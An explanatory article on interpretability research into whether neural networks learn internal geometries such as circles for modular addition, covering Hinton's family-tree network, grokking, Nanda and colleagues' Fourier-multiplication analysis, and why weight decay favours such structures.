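# Do neural networks discover internal geometries suited to problems that were never written down as rules?

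## What does it mean to learn a geometry instead of a rule?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by programmers. The procedure runs the network on examples, compares its answers with the right ones, and changes every weight a little to reduce the errors. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, sometimes find that a network's internal activity has a shape that suits the problem. In a network that adds hours on a clock, for instance, the twelve hours may lie on a circle, although nobody put the circle there or told the network the rule for adding hours. Researchers disagree about how much these shapes explain.

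### Examples, embeddings and activation space

A network's units are arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number, its activity. A unit above the input layer multiplies each activity in the layer below by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The training examples specify the inputs and the desired outputs, but not the activities in the layers between, which are called hidden layers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a way to train such networks. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. The procedure works backwards from the output layer to find how E would change with each weight w, then changes the weight by a small step against that slope, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. The formula has no term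 for any rule behind the examples.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a good score on them is little evidence that it generalises. Researchers therefore test it on examples held out of training.

Problems made of symbols need one more step because a network computes with numbers. Usually, each symbol gets its own input unit. Presenting a symbol means turning its unit on and leaving the others off, so the next layer receives only the weights on that unit's connections. This list of weights is the symbol's embedding. It starts out random, and training changes it along with the network's other weights.

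Two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, and 128 numbers can mark a point in a 128-dimensional space. Nobody can draw that space, but distance and direction have their usual meanings there. The possible patterns of activity in one layer of a network make up the layer's activation space. The representational geometry is the arrangement of points in that space, including the distances and directions between them and the loops and surfaces they form.

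The arrangement matters because each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of a point's coordinates. Two symbols whose points lie close together therefore produce nearly the same sum, and a change that training makes in response to one symbol largely carries over to the other. A direction can also represent a relation. If the step from child to parent points the same way in every family, one adjustment to the weights works for all of them.

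### The twelve-hour clock

Addition on a clock face is about the simplest problem in which a shape can take the place of a rule. Eleven o'clock plus two hours is one o'clock. There are 12 × 12 = 144 such sums, and there are quite different ways to represent their answers.

A table could list all 144 sums of two hours on a 12-hour clock. A shorter written rule would be to add the two numbers and subtract 12 when the total exceeds 12. For 8 + 6, this gives 14 − 12 = 2. One could also place the hours around a circle, 30 degrees apart, with 12 at 0°. Then 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The circle needs no separate step for subtracting 12, because going past 360° leads back to the start.

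The table, the instruction and the circle give identical answers on the full set of sums, so their answers cannot be used to tell them apart. If training covers 96 of the sums and leaves out 48, a table of those 96 gives no better than a one-in-twelve guess on the rest, while the instruction and the circle get them all right. Testing on held-out sums can therefore show whether a network has only memorized a table, but finding out whether it uses the instruction or the circle requires looking inside it.

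A person who knows clocks can draw the circle at once, but the network receives only arbitrary symbols. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of this kind, mostly with 97 numbers in place of 12. (Grokking is their name for good performance on held-out examples that arrives long after the network has fitted the training examples perfectly.) They describe the inputs as "discrete symbols with no internal structure", so nothing in the symbols marks 3 as the neighbour of 4. The network can learn this only from the answers: 3 + 1 comes out the same as 4 + 12, 3 + 2 the same as 4 + 1, 3 + 3 the same as 4 + 2, and so on round the table.

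Power and colleagues point out the odd consequence that, for a prime number p, a network cannot distinguish addition modulo p − 1 from multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p, where "modulo" means keeping only the remainder after division. For example, multiplying numbers from 1 to 12 and keeping the remainder after division by 13 gives the same table as adding hours on a clock, with the hours renamed. Hour k becomes the remainder when 2 to the power k is divided by 13, so hours 8, 6 and 2 become 9, 12 and 4. On the clock, 8 + 6 gives 2, and correspondingly 9 × 12 = 108 leaves a remainder of 4. A circle would suit this multiplication problem too, but the numbers around it would run 1, 2, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7. The network gets no order from the numerals, so any order it finds has to come from the operation.

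Networks do not always find a geometry. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and none generalised within the allotted training time, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table. The networks had in effect memorised their examples as a lookup table.

### Hinton's family trees

Much of this work builds on an experiment in Hinton (1986), *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, which trained a network on two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The two family trees have the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Triples such as (Colin, has-mother, Victoria) describe both trees completely, using twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network was given the first person and the relationship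 and had to name the second person. There were 104 such questions, eight of them with two right answers (Colin has two aunts), and Hinton used 100 for training.

Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so in the input "all pairs of concepts are equally similar". The next layer had only six units for the person, so the network had to encode each person economically. After 1,500 passes through the examples, Hinton inspected the weights. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activity patterns. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. The training triples contained no term for nationality, generation or branch.

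No unit encoded the first person's sex, probably, Hinton thought, because it was no use for the task. Each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt, for example, is always a woman. However, one of the six units that encoded the relationship was used entirely to predict the sex of the answer.

Hinton described features and similar patterns, but the six activities can also be treated as coordinates that place each person in a six-dimensional space. The two families nearly overlap in most directions and are separated along one, while the three generations lie in order along another.

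The lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, contrast a symbolic rule with the features a network uses. The rule is that if x has mother y, and y has husband z, then x has father z. The network infers the answer from features instead. If the person is of generation 3 and the relationship requires someone one generation up, the answer is of generation 2. Nationality and branch of the family narrow the choice further.

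There was some evidence that the network had gone beyond memory, but not much. Hinton trained it twice from different random weights, and it answered all four held-out questions in one run and three of the four in the other. Rumelhart and colleagues, who presented the same experiment in *Nature*, mention only the perfect score. In the four test cases Hinton displayed, the network also had a slight tendency to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, which is the mistake to expect if the two families nearly coincide in activation space. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) later reported that networks of this type typically made one or two errors with only four cases held out, and that the 1986 network had trouble when more than four were held out.

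Paccanaro and Hinton's remedy was to give each person or number a vector and each relationship or operation a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns and stretches vectors. The system learned both in training. On the original family problem, vectors of three numbers were enough to get every answer right with twelve triples held out of training. They also tried the digits 0 to 9 with the operations −4 to +4 modulo 10. The system learned from 70 of the 90 facts and then answered all 90 correctly. The vectors for the ten digits were evenly spaced on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the matrices for the operations were rotations.

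Someone placing the digits on a circle by hand would put them 36° apart in counting order. Then 4 sits at 144°, "+3" is a turn of 108°, and the result is 252°, where 7 sits. Addition was also a turn on the learned circle, but the digits were in a different order. Its turn for "+1" was about 108° backwards, so neighbours on the circle differ by 3, and counting from 0 up to 9 and back to 0 means going round three times. Researchers call this number of trips round the circle the frequency. A frequency of 3 works as well as a frequency of 1 because no two digits land on the same spot.

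This system's designers helped it by deciding beforehand that every operation would act on vectors as a matrix. That is much of what a rotation requires, but they did not supply the circle. Sutskever and Hinton, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, kept the matrices and reported excellent generalisation in both modular arithmetic and family relationships. Power and colleagues used a transformer, the general-purpose design behind current language models, and the circle still appeared in some of their networks even though the design has no such provision for arithmetic.

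### The descriptive, causal and contrastive claims

"The network learned a circle" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the network's activations have a shape that matches the problem. Power and colleagues' result is an example of this descriptive claim. They took the output-layer vectors that represent the numbers and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby points close together. Some of the plots showed a ring. They did not test whether altering the ring would change the network's answers, so the plots do not rule out that the network has a ring but adds by other means.

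The causal claim is that the network uses the shape to compute its answers. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 post by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, gives a clear example. Goodfire's researchers trained a network on images of a car in a valley to predict the next image from the car's current state and a push to the left or right. The embeddings of images with the car in different places lay along a curved line. The researchers fitted a manifold (a smooth curve or surface on which a set of activation points lies) to these embeddings and moved the network's activation along it. In the predicted images, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activation in a straight line between two points,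 cutting across the bend, the images became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

That is good evidence that the later layers get the car's position from the curve, but it does not reveal the whole calculation. In modular addition, more than one calculation can use the same shape. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, from April 2024, Ziming Liu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes two different algorithms that both place the numbers on a circle. Varieties of these two made up about 40% of the algorithms his team found in its networks, and the team could not decipher the rest.

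The stronger, contrastive claim is that the network has learned a geometry and not a rule. For example, the family-tree network would have features for generation and branch but nothing equivalent to the rule about mothers and husbands. Hinton and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that the network needs no explicit inference and can "intuit" the answer in a single pass. Yet in the same slides they argue that vectors of features can "implement a relational graph", the structure favoured by the rival theory of concepts, so a network with the vectors could also have the graph. The clock raises the same problem. Because "add the angles and drop any full turn" is an instruction too, even a perfect demonstration that a network adds by means of its circle would leave the contrastive claim unproved. The claim is part of a long debate between connectionists, who explain intelligence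 by learning in networks, and defenders of symbolic rules. Hinton still opened a lecture with this division, as described in University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton's lecture on AI* (2025).

Researchers are most confident in the descriptive claim that networks contain curved structure. Goodfire's researchers call the evidence for it "abundant and undeniable", citing loops for days and months in language models, curves for years, and smooth surfaces for colours in image models. They also call geometric structures "the data structures of neural networks". That is a causal claim about networks in general, and it needs much more support than one small network involving a car can provide.

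Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, had already questioned how much such findings establish, telling Quanta Magazine in 2024 that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" beside the tasks that networks now perform. The loops in language models partly answer this objection, but a loop of months doesn't explain how a model writes an essay. Liu said of the two algorithms his team could read that "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret". His remark raises a worry about selection, since researchers are most likely to notice shapes they can already name.

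Hinton suggested in 1986 that one could simply specify the set of people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means that a person is old. He described the network's success as agreement with the structure "which we attribute to the domain". An observer who had never heard of generations would see only that unit 2 sorts 24 names into three groups.

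## How does a trained network add numbers on a circle?

The most detailed answer is for a small network that adds modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the network's calculation from its trained weights. They found that it places each number on several circles, adds by rotation, and then compares the result with every possible answer.

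### The calculation step by step

The network is a one-layer transformer. It receives three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112, and must output a + b modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They applied weight decay, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the network got nearly all the held-out pairs right.

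Each number first becomes an embedding of 128 numbers. An attention layer then combines the embeddings of a and b at the equals sign. Each of the layer's four heads forms a weighted average of information from a and b, with weights that depend on both numbers. The result goes to 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU to a weighted sum of its inputs, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output weights convert the neurons' activity into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer, and the network predicts the candidate with the highest logit.

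In addition modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1, the seven numbers go around the circle once, spaced 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The embedding contains the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of the point on the circle: (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. These cosines and sines are called Fourier features.

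The network now needs the coordinates of the point at 154.3° + 257.1°. Adding the two pairs of coordinates would not give them, but two identities from school trigonometry do. If w is the angle between one number and the next, then

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 3 and 5, the cosine is 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the sine is −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, the position of 1. The extra full turn has no effect, as on the clock.

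What remains is to turn that point into a score for each candidate c. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. A third identity makes this easy:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed, so the network can use them as output weights and finish the calculation with a weighted sum. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure Fourier multiplication.

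A network can run the procedure at several frequencies and add up the scores. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the first two frequencies give these:

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

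With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1, scores about 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2. At frequency 2, the closest wrong answers are 4 and 5. Because the wrong answers that come close at one frequency score much lower at the other, adding the two scores widens the lead to about 1.60.

Modulo 7, the second frequency helps but isn't necessary. Modulo 113, neighbours on the circle are only 3.2° apart, and one frequency gives the right answer a lead of only about 0.0015. This is true of every frequency, because 113 is prime and changing the frequency only changes which numbers are neighbours. At frequency 14, for example, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but frequency 35 rules it out with a score of −0.990. A candidate that is wrong by 16 scores high at both (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives it about −0.65. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56, which seems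 to be an error.) Adding the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weights gives the right answer a lead of about 2.41.

In principle, a lead of 0.0015 is enough, since the network's answer is whichever logit is highest. But training also favors confident predictions, which require a larger lead. To raise the lead to 10, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its logits by about 6,500, while a network with those five would have to multiply them by about four. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that the bigger multiplication would need.

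### The evidence that the network does this

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies above in their network. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, to the embeddings. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and random embeddings would contain all of them in similar amounts. The trained embeddings contained significant amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of these, so each number has a place on five circles at once. The attention weights and the activity of the neurons also rose and fell in regular waves as a and b changed.

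Periodic activity only suggests that a network adds on a circle. The output weights are better evidence. They form a grid of 113 rows and 512 columns, which could read up to 113 independent quantities from the neurons. This grid reads about ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its overall magnitude. Nanda and colleagues then checked the neurons' activity in these ten directions, and in each one a single term of the form cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. The identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) also requires the two products to have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and at frequency 14 the network had 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

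There are more than 1.4 million logits across all pairs and candidates. A sum of five terms cos(w(a + b − c)), with one adjustable coefficient for each frequency, explained 95% of their variance. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the logits with this formula and measured the loss on held-out pairs. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so it is 0 when that probability is always 1, and 4.73 when all 113 candidates are equally probable. The formula reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so it performed slightly better than the network it was derived from.

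Most neurons in the network respond mainly to one frequency. For 433 of the 512, an expression made of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. The 44 neurons for frequency 14 affect the logits only through the sine and cosine of that frequency, and the same holds for the other groups. When the researchers replaced the activity of all 433 neurons with the fitted expressions, accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%.

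The last test was ablation, which means removing part of a network's weights or activity to see how much performance depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer equal probability.

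Ablating the logits changes only the end of the calculation, so it tests what the logits consist of more than how the network computes them. The neuron experiments are better evidence for the causal claim because they intervene before the output weights. They are also much stronger evidence than Power and colleagues' plots of a ring.

Some of the network remains unexplained. The formula misses 5% of the variance in the logits, 79 neurons do not fit a single frequency, and the sixth frequency in the embeddings has no apparent use. The missing 5% is unlikely to contain a second method that the network relies on, because the network performs better without that 5%. But the test that replaced the other neurons does not show whether the 79 matter, because Nanda and colleagues left them running.

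The frequencies also vary with the random initial weights. In four more runs of the same design, the networks used three or four frequencies each, and one settled on 40, 44 and 53. Nanda and colleagues report that every network they trained with weight decay used some version of Fourier multiplication if it generalised, including networks with two layers and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. The formula fit less closely in a network trained on 80% of the pairs, where they found only two key frequencies. It explained 64% of the variance in the logits, even though the network gave almost no wrong answers.

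### How neurons multiply

The identities use products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs. The attention layer can, because each head multiplies what it takes from each number by a weight that depends on both numbers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weight each head gives to a is close to one half plus the difference between a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. Multiplying this weight by Fourier features gives the products. Two of the heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two cancel each other's waves and only amplify all five frequencies, so the neurons seem to compute the products at 14, 41 and 42.

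Replacing the ReLU curve with a square makes it easiest to see how neurons could supply these products. A neuron that squares cos(wa) + cos(wb) outputs the required product, 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), plus two error terms, cos²(wa) and cos²(wb).

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how such neurons together produce a reliable answer. They trained a simpler network, with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, to add all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights followed a wave of one frequency, cos(wa + φ), where the phase φ is an angle that shifts the wave. Its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with twice the phase, cos(wc + 2φ). Among neurons of the same frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the full circle.

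With a square in place of ReLU, one neuron's contribution to candidate c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the score from Fourier multiplication. It does not contain φ, because the doubled phase in the output weights cancels the phase that the square produces. The other two terms are errors that depend on φ. If the network sums over neurons with evenly spread phases, these errors cancel, while the first term grows with every neuron.

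Three neurons are enough to show this for 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1. The scores here omit the factor in front of the brackets, which is the same for every candidate. A neuron with phase 0° gives 3.25 to the wrong candidate, 0, and only 2.02 to the right one, 1. Adding neurons with phases 60° and 120° brings the totals to 1.87 for candidate 0 and 3.00 for candidate 1, exactly three times the scores in the table above. He and colleagues call this majority voting, although each neuron contributes an amount to every candidate's score instead of voting for one candidate.

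The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) cannot change the order of the candidates at one frequency, but it can make that frequency almost useless for some pairs. At frequency 1 modulo 113, 0 and 56 lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, so the factor is about 0.0002 and the network has to rely on other frequencies. This is a second reason for having several frequencies, besides the narrow lead.

Even with every frequency present, the factor leaves two false peaks in the logits. He and colleagues prove that these are at 2a and 2b, and that each is half the height of the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer is 1 and the false peaks are at 6 and 3. They call the result a "flawed indicator function", since a perfect one would be zero for all wrong answers. The prediction is still correct because the peak at the right answer is always the highest, and larger weights widen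 its lead.

The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the activation function squares its input, that every possible frequency is present with an equal number of neurons, and that the phases are perfectly balanced. Their own network came close to this, with all 11 frequencies that exist modulo 23. Nanda and colleagues' network used only 5 of 56 possible frequencies, so the formula for the peaks does not apply to it, though the account of the phases may.

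He and colleagues constructed networks with 128 neurons and weights of fixed size that show how much the balance matters. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and practically zero with all 11. When they kept all the frequencies but confined the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82, well above the 3.14 that results from assigning equal probability to all 23 numbers.

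Assuming a square instead of ReLU is less serious than it looks. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and with balanced phases the part in x cancels. The remaining part, in |x|, treats positive and negative sums alike, as a square does. He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in the trained network without retraining it. The network still got every sum right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is what guessing would achieve.

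Two other results deal with ReLU directly. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network in which attention takes a plain average of the two numbers, so the neurons do all the multiplying. Some researchers treat such networks as using a separate algorithm, the Pizza as opposed to the Clock, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) challenges this division. Yip and colleagues treat the neurons that share a frequency as samples from a continuous range of phases. The sum over these neurons then approximates an integral over all phases, which comes to two thirds of cos(w(a + b − c)), again the score from Fourier multiplication. A factor that depends on a − b appears here too, as |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for ReLU neurons with random phases, the probability of a right answer approaches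 1 as the number of neurons grows. Random phases are never perfectly balanced, so this is closer to a real network than He and colleagues' exact cancellation, although the proof concerns weights chosen by hand rather than learned in training.

### Adding letters in images

All these networks receive numbers as separate symbols and return a score for each answer. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues used pictures instead. They trained a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise. The model received images of two handwritten letters, with A to W standing for 0 to 22, and had to generate the letter for their sum modulo 23. The training data covered 90% of the pairs. If a pair was held out, its reverse was too, so the model could not find the answer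 by swapping the letters of a pair it had trained on.

The shapes of the letters help with the arithmetic no more than arbitrary symbols would. In the first experiment each letter had one fixed image, and the model eventually generalised almost perfectly. Its attention layer contained sines and cosines of the two numbers at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the next layer, just before the activation function, these single waves had mostly been replaced by products. The trigonometric identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the relevant directions at these four frequencies, and at most 1% at any other frequency.

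A model that outputs an image has no logits, so Kim and colleagues estimated those directions from the model's activity when they supplied the correct image in place of the answer. The evidence for the identities is therefore a close fit, with no equivalent of the ablations in Nanda and colleagues' network. That fit is good evidence that the identities describe the model's activity, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to produce its answer.

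The second experiment used 256 different images of each letter. The original design failed to generalise, and making it wider did not help. The activity that reached the attention layer still reflected how each image looked, so different versions of the same letter were not grouped together. Kim and colleagues then added a layer before attention that grouped the images more clearly by letter. With this layer, the model produced the right letter for about 94% of new combinations, as judged by a separate network trained to recognise handwriting. Apparently the model had to identify each letter before it could place it on a circle.

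This model removed the noise in 50 steps. In the early steps the picture was still a blur, but the activity for the possible answers already formed a ring, with most of the variation in five frequencies. As the letter took shape, the ring dissolved. To find out when the model does the arithmetic, Kim and colleagues inserted a partly noisy image of a wrong letter at different steps and let the model continue. If they inserted it early enough, the model could still turn it into the right letter. From step 20 onwards, the model always cleaned up the wrong letter instead.

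Across different moduli and two sets of handwriting, correction failed close to the step at which the frequencies lost concentration fastest (R² = 0.84). Kim and colleagues conclude that the model first calculates and then draws. That order is plausible, but the timing does not establish that the model stops correcting because the ring has disappeared. A wrong letter inserted late also contains less noise, so it is harder for the model to change into another letter.

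## When does the geometry form during training, and why?

A network's embeddings start out random, so any circle in them has to form during training. In small arithmetic tasks, the circle can form long after the network has fitted all its training examples.

### The delay before generalisation

Power and colleagues recorded an extreme delay in generalisation on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. (Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3.) They trained a transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Within 1,000 updates of the weights, it got nearly all the training examples right. It showed very little sign of generalising before 100,000 updates, and its accuracy on held-out examples came close to perfect only after nearly a million. During this delay, its loss on the held-out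 examples rose for a long time before it fell, so the network was giving more probability to wrong answers.

Power and colleagues left weight decay out of that run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The amount of training data also affects the delay. In a task with permutations of five objects, when networks trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes generalisation take five to eight times as long. Fitting the training examples, however, always took between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out examples tended to rise together.

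The delay is puzzling because the slope of the error, which drives changes to the weights, is close to zero once the network fits its training examples. Yet the network still moves from a solution that fails on new examples to one that works.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues looked for changes during the delay in their network for addition modulo 113. They already knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they defined two measures of how much earlier versions relied on them.

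Restricted loss is the loss computed after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It is low if the circles alone can give the right answers. Excluded loss is computed after removing only those five frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training pairs. Removing them should hardly affect a memorised table, because the table should be spread over all frequencies, but it should ruin the answers of a network that adds on circles.

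These measures divide the training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the training pairs | Loss on held-out pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that does a particular calculation. During the 8,000 passes of circuit formation, the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network increasingly relies on its circles, even for pairs it had already memorised. The ordinary training and held-out losses stay flat throughout this period, so they don't reveal the change.

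A gradual change inside the network can produce a sudden change in accuracy because the memorised part interferes with the circles. On a held-out pair, the memorised part has no information about the right answer, so it effectively adds noise to the logits. Suppose, for illustration, that the circles put the right answer 2 points ahead of every other candidate and that the noise typically raises or lowers each logit by about 2 points. The largest gain among the 112 wrong candidates is then about 5 points, which puts that candidate ahead of the right answer. If the noise shrinks to a quarter of that size, the largest gain is only about 1.3 points, and the right answer usually scores highest even if the circles haven't changed.

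Nanda and colleagues found similar phases in other networks. But their measures work only in hindsight, because researchers must analyse the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Both measures also apply to the logits, so they show how much of the network's output comes from the circles, but not how neatly the embeddings are arranged.

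### How examples push embeddings into a shape

The training examples partly push the network towards a regular shape. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, studied this in a simple network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes only the sum to its later layers, the decoder. The task was ordinary addition, without the clock's wrap-around.

Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. Let the embeddings be E(5) = (1, 2), E(6) = (2, 4), E(8) = (4, 1) and E(9) = (5, 3). Then E(6) + E(8) and E(5) + E(9) both equal (6, 5). The decoder receives the same input in both cases, so if it has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8, it will also answer 14 for 5 + 9. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, since the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 8 to 9. In general, if a + d = b + c and E(a) + E(d) = E(b) + E(c), an answer learned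 for one pair also applies to the other.

Training can also create parallelograms. If two pairs with the same total are both in the training set, the decoder has to give the same answer for both. If, as Liu and colleagues assume, the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs, the two sums of embeddings must be equal. Each match is therefore an equation that the embeddings have to satisfy.

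With only the numbers 0 to 3, a few equations determine the whole arrangement. Training on 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2, and training on 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 puts 2 halfway between 1 and 3. The four numbers must then lie evenly spaced on a straight line. If 1 + 2 is also in the training set, the network will get 0 + 3 right without having seen it.

The digits 0 to 9 have 55 different sums, ignoring order. Liu and colleagues calculated that the equations usually force the digits onto an evenly spaced line once the training set contains more than about 40% of these sums, or roughly 22. With fewer sums, other arrangements usually fit just as well. The networks they trained changed behaviour at about the same fraction. Above that fraction, the embeddings form a line faster when the training set is larger, which agrees with Power and colleagues' finding that more data shortens the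 delay.

However, the theory doesn't carry over directly to a clock. Equal sums would make every step from one hour to the next the same, and twelve of these steps would have to lead back to the start. That is possible only if the step is zero, which puts all the hours on one spot. A circle satisfies a weaker condition. On a clock face with a radius of 1, E(3) + E(5) and E(2) + E(6) both point towards 4 o'clock, but their lengths are 1.73 and 1, so the decoder has to learn to ignore the difference in length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a measure of distance that counts sums as equal if the decoder treats them as the same.

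Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and looked at its embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. While the network was only memorising, the plots showed no structure. A circle appeared at about the time the network reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs. This fits the idea that the circle makes generalisation possible, although they caution that PCA can miss structure that is already there.

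### Small weights

The parallelogram theory explains which arrangements allow a network to generalise, but a network with enough weights can fit its training pairs without forming any of these arrangements. Weight decay is one explanation for why the network keeps changing after it has fitted the pairs, since it still shrinks the weights when the error is almost zero.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model that takes two numbers and outputs w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which it fits whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Musat started the model at w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Gradient descent on the error quickly moved the weights to about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then moved them slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to the point with the smallest sum of squares, about (1, 1),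 where the model could add any two numbers.

Musat proves a general version for networks trained with squared error. Near the set of all weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly, the slope of the error is almost perpendicular to the set, so the error keeps the weights close to the set but barely moves them along it. Weight decay moves them along the set in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest. The proof assumes very weak weight decay, extremely small steps and enough weights to memorise every example.

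A simulation of addition modulo 37 suggests that this pressure can produce circles. At every step, Musat set the output weights to the values that best fit the training pairs, given the current embeddings, so the training error was zero from the start. Accuracy on held-out pairs was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. Meanwhile, the embeddings formed circles of equal size in planes at right angles to one another. A better fit could not have caused this, because the fit was already perfect. But the simulated network had only two layers, and the proof does not cover the loss that Nanda and colleagues used.

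Small weights don't guarantee the right answer either. The example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number", which needs the weights (0, 2). If that were the rule behind the data, weight decay would still move the weights to (1, 1), and the model would generalise wrongly. The preference for small weights helps in modular addition because adding on circles takes less weight than memorising, as Nanda and colleagues found. Their network's sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup.

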